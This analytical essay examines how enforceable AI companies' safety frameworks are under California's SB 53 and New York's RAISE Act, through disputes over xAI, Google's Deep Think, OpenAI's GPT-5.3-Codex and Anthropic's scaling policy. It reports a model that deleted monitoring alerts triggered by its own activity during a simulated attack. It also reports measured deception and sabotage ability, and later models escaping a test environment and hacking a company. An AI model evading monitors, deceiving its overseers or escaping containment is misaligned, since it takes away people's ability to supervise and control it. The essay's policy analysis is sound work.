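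The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, describes this as a correction. He says Google settled on the position that the upgrade did not technically trigger the framework, but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them soon. He welcomed the tests but objected to treating them as optional. He also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who worried that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny while those that publish nothing avoid it. xAI's experience supports Calvin's concern, since critics could prove the MASK breach only because xAI had published the score.

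A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on this model, so that for seven days the public was using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) gives this some support, describing the upgraded Deep Think as the "technical foundation" of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for its architecture and training data. Gallagher is probably right that Google's first answer was misleading, but whether an upgrade counts as a new model depends partly on how the company names it.

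Whether the model was new or an upgrade also matters less than the dispute suggests, because the framework's wording covers updates. Even an upgrade required an evaluation if the gain in performance was material, and a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% looks material. Google might reply that the comparison is unfair because only one of the models had extra time to reason, and that success at abstract puzzles need not make a model more dangerous. Its past conduct counts against that reply. In August 2025 it gave an earlier version of Deep Think a separate review under the framework because of what The Decoder quotes as "exceptional differences" from previous models.

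Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Google DeepMind fully evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, focusing on Deep Think, and found that it reached none of the critical levels. It exceeded the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had. It was also better than its predecessor at recognising facts about its own situation, and it almost always solved three test problems that no other model had solved consistently.

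If Google completed these tests before 12 February, it may have done everything the quoted sentence of the framework requires and only published late. Otherwise, it released a materially stronger model without first doing the evaluation it had promised. Google said the extra tests confirmed the model "was safe to launch", which suggests it completed them before the release, but it gave no dates.

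### How much the frameworks promise

These disputes were possible because xAI and Google had written policies definite enough to argue about. To see how often companies do this, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

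Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company could reach 54% by copying, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve companies had already adopted.

The low scores need careful interpretation because Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding standard, from industries with decades of practice, and scored only what the frameworks contain. As with Wang and colleagues' scores, good unpublished practices earned no credit, and a company that ignored a detailed framework would still score well. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether thresholds were adequate, so a limit that permits lying on nearly half of all questions could still earn credit. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

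Their scores matter less for compliance than their finding that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept them. Naver, a South Korean company, promises to evaluate its models "every three months or when performance increases sixfold". Anyone who knows the evaluation dates can check the three-month interval, but the sixfold threshold depends on how Naver measures performance. Google's framework, by contrast, contains the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google would keep to that wording whether or not it made updates, whatever its reasons.

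The same is true of many promises about what a company will do in an emergency. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the company decides that running the system would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less on whether they clearly commit to halting development when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic was one of the four that scored higher, but it has since weakened its promise to pause.

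A company's overall score is not a reliable guide to whether its promises can be checked. Naver scored only 10% but has one of the clearest testing schedules. xAI also scored below the median, but METR singles out xAI and the coding company Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. xAI's use of benchmarks made it unusually easy to show that it had broken its policy. A company that had promised only to keep dishonesty at "an acceptable level" could have released the same model, with the same dishonesty score, and nobody could have shown a violation.

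## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

xAI exceeded its own limit on dishonesty four months before SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after the law took effect, and the Midas Project accused it of a violation.

### How a company's own rules become binding

SB 53's main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The words "comply with" make the developer's own promises binding, although the state neither wrote nor approved them and the developer could lawfully have left them out.

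The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer must also address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But it only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer could probably cover outside evaluators by writing that it doesn't use any.

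SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm", at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under the statute but would not meet OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms, but a framework that dealt only with harms above OpenAI's threshold would arguably not satisfy SB 53.

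A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't require the justification to be good, and it doesn't forbid a developer to weaken its framework.

The 30 days run from the change, so a developer can change its wording weeks before it publishes the new version. Suppose a developer changes "will test" to "may test" on 1 June, releases an untested model on 2 June and publishes the new wording on 30 June. It has met the publication deadline, but the statute does not settle whether the old wording, still the only public version on 2 June, bound the developer that day. A court might well decide that the old wording did, since otherwise the public could never be sure which rules were in force.

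A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Google could no longer legally release a covered model like Gemini 2.5 Pro and publish the documentation weeks later. The dispute over Deep Think would be harder to settle, because each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

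Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

### Who has to comply and what a breach costs

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The law requires a framework only from "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

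A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The fine for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state Attorney General can sue to recover it. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the penalty provision applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that published no transparency report would break the law without risking this fine.

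The act does not explain how to count violations. If a developer releases a model without three promised safeguards and leaves it on the market for a month, a court could find one violation, three, or one for each day. The count greatly affects the size of the penalty, and a $1 million penalty for a single violation would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company subject to it.

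### What the legislature narrowed

SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and independent audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

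SB 53 itself then lost several provisions, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes to efforts to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
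| False or misleading statements | No good-faith exception | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

The legislature kept the duty to comply with the framework, the provision that matters most for broken promises. But it dropped the audits, which would have given someone outside the company a regular chance to notice a breach. Without them, the Attorney General depends largely on what developers publish, employees report and watchdogs spot. The audits would not have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex, because they would have begun four years too late.

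### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

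GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and reached the company's warning thresholds on two other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

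OpenAI described extensive safeguards against people who might misuse the model, including automated monitoring and identity checks. The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. In its complaint, the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put safeguards against misalignment in place, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

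OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of any model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

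### Two readings of the framework

The disputed rule is in a table with separate columns for a model's capability, the risk that capability creates and the safeguards OpenAI will apply. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The condition OpenAI relies on comes from the risk column, where OpenAI warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass its technical controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk.

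OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere under the framework, staff are meant to identify how a deployment could cause severe harm before they choose safeguards. The only risk in this row that clearly involves a misaligned model depends on long-range autonomy, so for a model without that ability, the safeguard would protect against something that cannot happen.

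However, the line on misalignment safeguards already contains one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. Two other passages also make more sense if the safeguard applies to every model with High cybersecurity capability.

| Passage | If every High cybersecurity model needs the safeguard | If only models that also have long-range autonomy need it |
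|---|---|---|
| The risk column mentions long-range autonomy | This explains why the safeguard matters | This sets a condition for the safeguard |
| An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to show that misalignment risk is low enough | A developer can use this to meet the requirement | This has almost no use, because a model without autonomy is already exempt |
| A second table calls for a misalignment report on autonomous models that are High in any category | This extends protection to areas such as biology | This already covers much of what the cybersecurity rule adds |

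The strongest evidence is in the appendix, which gives five arguments that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The first is that the model cannot act autonomously, which only makes sense as an argument if some models without autonomy have to go through the process. The appendix calls its examples illustrative, so this isn't conclusive, but the list suggests that OpenAI originally treated a lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy the rule, not as an exemption from it.

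The second table is less clear. Under its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI will require a misalignment report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Taken literally, this would require a report on every High model, including the earlier ones that OpenAI had treated as High in biology, though the entry presumably applies only to autonomous models because it is about autonomy. OpenAI can fairly cite this wording as evidence that the drafting was loose throughout.

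Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, that High cybersecurity capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, adding "probably". His summary supports the Midas Project's reading, though the "probably" slightly supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

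The Midas Project's reading fits the rule's wording better, while OpenAI's fits the stated reason for the rule. The wording should probably prevail, because the public and the Attorney General could read it before the release but had no way to know OpenAI's intentions.

OpenAI might also argue that the rule never applied, because it had treated the model as High only as a precaution. The framework partly supports this, since it requires OpenAI only to "start to work on safeguards" when a model seems likely to cross a threshold but nobody has formally determined that it has. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", and it is hard to see why that would include the safeguards against misuse but not the ones against misalignment. OpenAI did not rely on this argument in the card's note or in the response that Nolan reports.

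### Whether the model was autonomous

The two readings differ mainly in whether OpenAI must prove that a model lacks long-range autonomy. If the rule covers every High cybersecurity model, OpenAI could still have complied by proving this for GPT-5.3-Codex. The appendix describes the evidence for this as tests showing that the model "cannot act autonomously" in the way the threat requires. On OpenAI's reading, the company needs no such proof, and the safeguards become mandatory only once it concludes that a model is autonomous.

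OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. It told Nolan that the results had been confirmed by internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework and advises on releases. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy when an earlier, weaker model already led the world on measures of autonomous work.

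The other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. In one of them, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, and deleted the alerts its own activity had triggered. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular tested it on under realistic constraints.

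OpenAI also applied its caution unevenly. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model could automate complete cyberattacks. The framework's own example of long-range autonomy is carrying out a complete cyberattack without human direction. Long-range autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it, so the two abilities are not identical. But if uncertainty was enough to trigger one set of safeguards, OpenAI needed a reason why it was not enough to trigger the other, and the card doesn't give one.

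If the rule did apply, OpenAI had probably not met it. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the framework requires it to justify its safeguards. OpenAI might have argued instead that the model was well aligned, which is another of the five options in the appendix. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found low but nonzero rates of deceptive behaviour and a greater ability to sabotage AI research than in earlier models. OpenAI cited its monitoring as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave, but it did not claim to have shown this to the standard the framework requires.

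### Whether a later clarification can cure a breach

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework in January. SB 53 would have allowed it to add the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy", publish the new version with a justification, and release GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards. Critics could have objected to the weaker rule but would have had no good argument that OpenAI had violated it. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

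Instead, OpenAI published a system card on the day of the release that explained what it had meant, and it promised to make the framework clearer. The legal effect of that explanation depends on whether it clarified the rule or changed it. If the rule had always depended on autonomy, the explanation only described it, and OpenAI had nothing to correct. If the rule had covered every High cybersecurity model, OpenAI was announcing a weaker rule, which can excuse only what happens after it takes effect. SB 53 gives developers no grace period to correct a breach and does not make changes to a framework retroactive. A prompt correction could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the breach.

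The disputed safeguard concerns use inside the company, and OpenAI's staff were probably using the model widely before its public release. If so, even a rule change that took effect on 5 February came too late to cover that earlier use. OpenAI could respond that "large-scale" is undefined and that its internal use was too small to count, although it described its monitoring as a "large-scale" system covering all internal use of Codex through its standard tools.

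If the note was a material change, OpenAI also had until 7 March to publish a modified framework and a justification. A sentence in one model's system card is a poor substitute, because someone who reads only the framework would still see the old wording. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a separate security incident, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

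### What the good-faith exception covers

OpenAI may sincerely have believed that its framework did not require the safeguards. Under SB 53, that belief could excuse a false or misleading statement, but not a failure to comply with the framework. The exception is in subdivision (e), which covers such statements, and it applies only to "this subdivision", as the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows. Subdivision (a), which contains the duty to comply, has no such exception.

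If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore have violated its framework through an honest mistake. Its statement that it had complied would still be lawful if OpenAI believed it and had reasonable grounds to. The real ambiguities in the framework would help OpenAI show that its belief was reasonable, though a sincere but careless reading would not be enough. If documents showed that OpenAI's staff had understood the rule to cover every High cybersecurity model and invented the other reading shortly before the release, the exception would not apply.

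The case that OpenAI made a misleading statement seems weaker than the case that it breached its framework. OpenAI disclosed the ambiguity, the lack of good tests for autonomy and the limits of its monitoring in the same document that announced the model, so readers had the facts they needed to disagree with its conclusion. The Midas Project's complaint relies heavily on those disclosures.

### Who could settle the dispute

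Only a court can legally determine whether OpenAI violated SB 53, and only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The Midas Project can complain publicly or pass on evidence. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of incidents and internal risks, but the act gives it no power to interpret a developer's framework.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decisions, and a committee of the board can review those decisions. The framework also commits OpenAI to investigate reports of "noncompliance with this policy" and take corrective action. These procedures determine what the company does, but a court would not have to accept the company's interpretation of the framework.

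It is uncertain how a court would read an ambiguous framework. Under SB 53, courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours treating a published safeguard as binding. In contract disputes, courts often resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the document, and OpenAI alone wrote its framework. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts are reluctant to impose penalties when a rule did not give fair warning. The fair-warning argument is less persuasive from a company that drafted the rule itself and noticed the problem before the release.

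A court would also need to establish that the *Preparedness Framework* was the framework OpenAI had to follow under SB 53 in February. The Midas Project assumed it was, and OpenAI reportedly disputed only what the document meant. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal duties and explained that the older framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). That change does not show which document was binding in February.

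The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. A lack of public action is therefore weak evidence that the state has not looked into the complaint. The Midas Project repeated the allegation in July, after newer OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Nolan's (2026) article on the renewed dispute, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported no ruling, lawsuit or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

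Johnston argued in July that the newer models clearly had long-range autonomy, so even on OpenAI's reading the misalignment safeguards should now be in place. This is a good argument about the newer models, which reportedly operated on their own for days. It is much weaker when applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had released several months of improvements between that model and the newer ones.

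### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The ban would have applied regardless of what a developer's own framework said, so OpenAI could not have answered a complaint under it just by showing that its framework was ambiguous.

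Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Her office said the amendments reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to submit required reports or makes false statements. The announcement did not list a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a separate ground for a penalty, but it was only a summary, and the act does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI now groups the act with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as "harmonized approaches".

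The New York act sets a higher penalty for repeated violations than SB 53 does and, unlike SB 53, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

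## Separate legal and voluntary documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, but the developer can keep other policies outside that duty. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework that California can enforce and a separate, older safety framework that it mostly can't.

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI separated its documents in a similar way in May 2026. It designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework, the document at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for practices that go further than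 the law.

One reason to have separate legal and voluntary documents is that they define the danger differently. Both compliance frameworks use figures close to the statute's, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only far larger harms and Anthropic's voluntary policy is about existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Breaking a promise in the compliance framework can also lead to a fine, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep that document general and put specific promises elsewhere, though neither company mentions this incentive.

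### Cyber offence in the four documents

The table compares the documents on one risk, that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks. The details of Anthropic's compliance framework and of OpenAI's promises at its two danger levels come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies on safety.

| Document | Levels for cyber offence | What the company promises | Would a breach violate SB 53? |
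|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Two: meaningful help with attacks, and fully autonomous attacks | To make a safety argument matched to the level | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | None | Nothing specific to cyber offence | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above "acceptable risk levels" | Yes |
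| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | Particular safeguards at High, and a halt to development at Critical | Not by itself |

Suppose OpenAI released, without safeguards against misuse, a model that could carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended network. This would clearly break the Preparedness Framework, which calls for such safeguards at the High level. Whether it would break the law is less clear. The model would be in Tier 2 of the Frontier Governance Framework, which is defined much like High, but that framework lists no safeguards for Tier 2. Only its general rule about acceptable risk applies, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The release would be unlawful if OpenAI had skipped the evaluations that the framework requires before deployment, or had found the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. If OpenAI had sincerely found the risk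 acceptable, the Attorney General would have a much harder case.

If Anthropic released the same model without the safety argument that its compliance framework requires, it would break the law. But it would not break any promise about cyberattacks in its Responsible Scaling Policy, because version 3.4, dated July 2026, contains none. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026 without explaining why. Earlier versions had listed them only as a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic still restricted access to its Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026, although the policy didn't require it to.

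A breach of the Preparedness Framework could still have legal consequences in two ways. First, SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk covers statements about either document. If OpenAI announced that it had applied the safeguards for High when it had not, the announcement could be unlawful even though skipping the safeguards was not. Second, the Frontier Governance Framework cites an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves deployments. A court might treat that appendix as part of the legal framework, though OpenAI could argue that it was only pointing readers to further information.

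Since the split, OpenAI's legal document has lacked one important promise. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent of the misalignment safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project could still accuse it of breaking its word, but would have much more trouble arguing that it violated SB 53.

OpenAI can also change the Preparedness Framework without following the statute's rules on amendments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was preparing a revision in August, after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. New monitoring had added about 20% to its computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical and described stronger safeguards for its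 release. The halt to development was presumably meant to last only until such safeguards existed. If so, OpenAI may have kept its promise, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to enforce it.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for any major model released since it adopted the Frontier Governance Framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

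OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This is a weak legal defence because OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so it has to follow that document even if it relies on another one day to day.

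The wording of the framework gives OpenAI a better defence. Forlini describes a promise to give each model a tier from one to three in four categories, with different safeguards for each tier, but the framework doesn't go that far. It has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, and doesn't list safeguards by tier for any category. It also doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

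Other passages are firmer. Before deployment, models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" designed to show whether they have reached a new risk tier. OpenAI also writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. So OpenAI has promised to use the tiers internally, which it could have done without publishing the results.

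For cyberattacks, the missing label probably matters little, because anyone could work out the tier by comparing the two documents. Tier 3 covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, which is almost exactly how OpenAI described the Critical level that Astra had reached.

A missing assessment of loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain. The framework calls these tiers "exploratory", except for risks related to AI self-improvement, and warns that they "may evolve substantially". It does not say that OpenAI will ignore the tiers in the meantime, and another passage lists loss of control among the risks whose severity and probability OpenAI "currently" estimates. For harmful manipulation, however, OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to assessing the risk. The "exploratory" label is therefore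 a much better excuse for a missing assessment of manipulation than for one of loss of control.

SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Under the framework, OpenAI documents its risk assessments in a model report, which it treats as that transparency report. If OpenAI estimated the risk of losing control of Astra but left the estimate out, it may have published an incomplete report. If it made no estimate, it seems not to have followed its own framework.

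OpenAI's best answer would be that it assessed the risk under other headings. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, and the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex included tests for deception and sabotage. Forlini's statement that nothing in the newer cards corresponds to any of the four categories is too strong, since the same article reports Astra's cybersecurity rating. But the Midas Project has a reasonable case that scattered test results don't amount to an estimate of how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. This case is much stronger than its complaint about missing labels.

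California has not settled how much a developer must write to satisfy its own framework. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began as a set of if-then promises. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. A 2025 version described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" Anthropic had adequate safeguards.

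Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, contained a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many people took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

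Anthropic had weakened smaller promises before 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, and later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic explained that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees able to steal one. That is plausible, but Anthropic still weakened the rule just before it applied.

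Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moved its most demanding promises into the industry recommendations. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is above an acceptable level | Do not train or deploy the model | If Anthropic proceeds, explain why the benefits justify the risk |
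| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at a future safety level | Recommended for the industry |
| Effect of competitors on future safeguards | Start high, and go lower if competitors are lax | Start lower, and go higher if competitors are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| A model able to replace an entry-level AI researcher | Show that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |

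Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place, including ASL-3. It also kept two conditional promises to delay. If only Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay its own models if necessary. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies' models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

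### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 replaces the promise to pause with promises to inform people. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its public models and some internal ones, assesses the total risk, and explains why the company is continuing. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

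Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals such as keeping central records of all its critical development work. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic (2026) promises on the roadmap's page to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it can't meet it.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand a review. About once a year, Anthropic will hire a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

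These promises are easier to check than the old one. If six months pass without a Risk Report, anyone can see that Anthropic has broken its policy. To prove a breach of the old policy, outsiders would have had to show that risks were above "acceptable levels", which is much harder. But Anthropic could publish every report on time and still release a model that it considers dangerous.

Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026. In version 3.1, it added that it might pause in situations its promises don't cover, but it didn't commit to doing so. Version 3.4 reduced the minimum audience for fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees. Anthropic said that as it grows, it needs to restrict very sensitive information. The change still weakens a safeguard, because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

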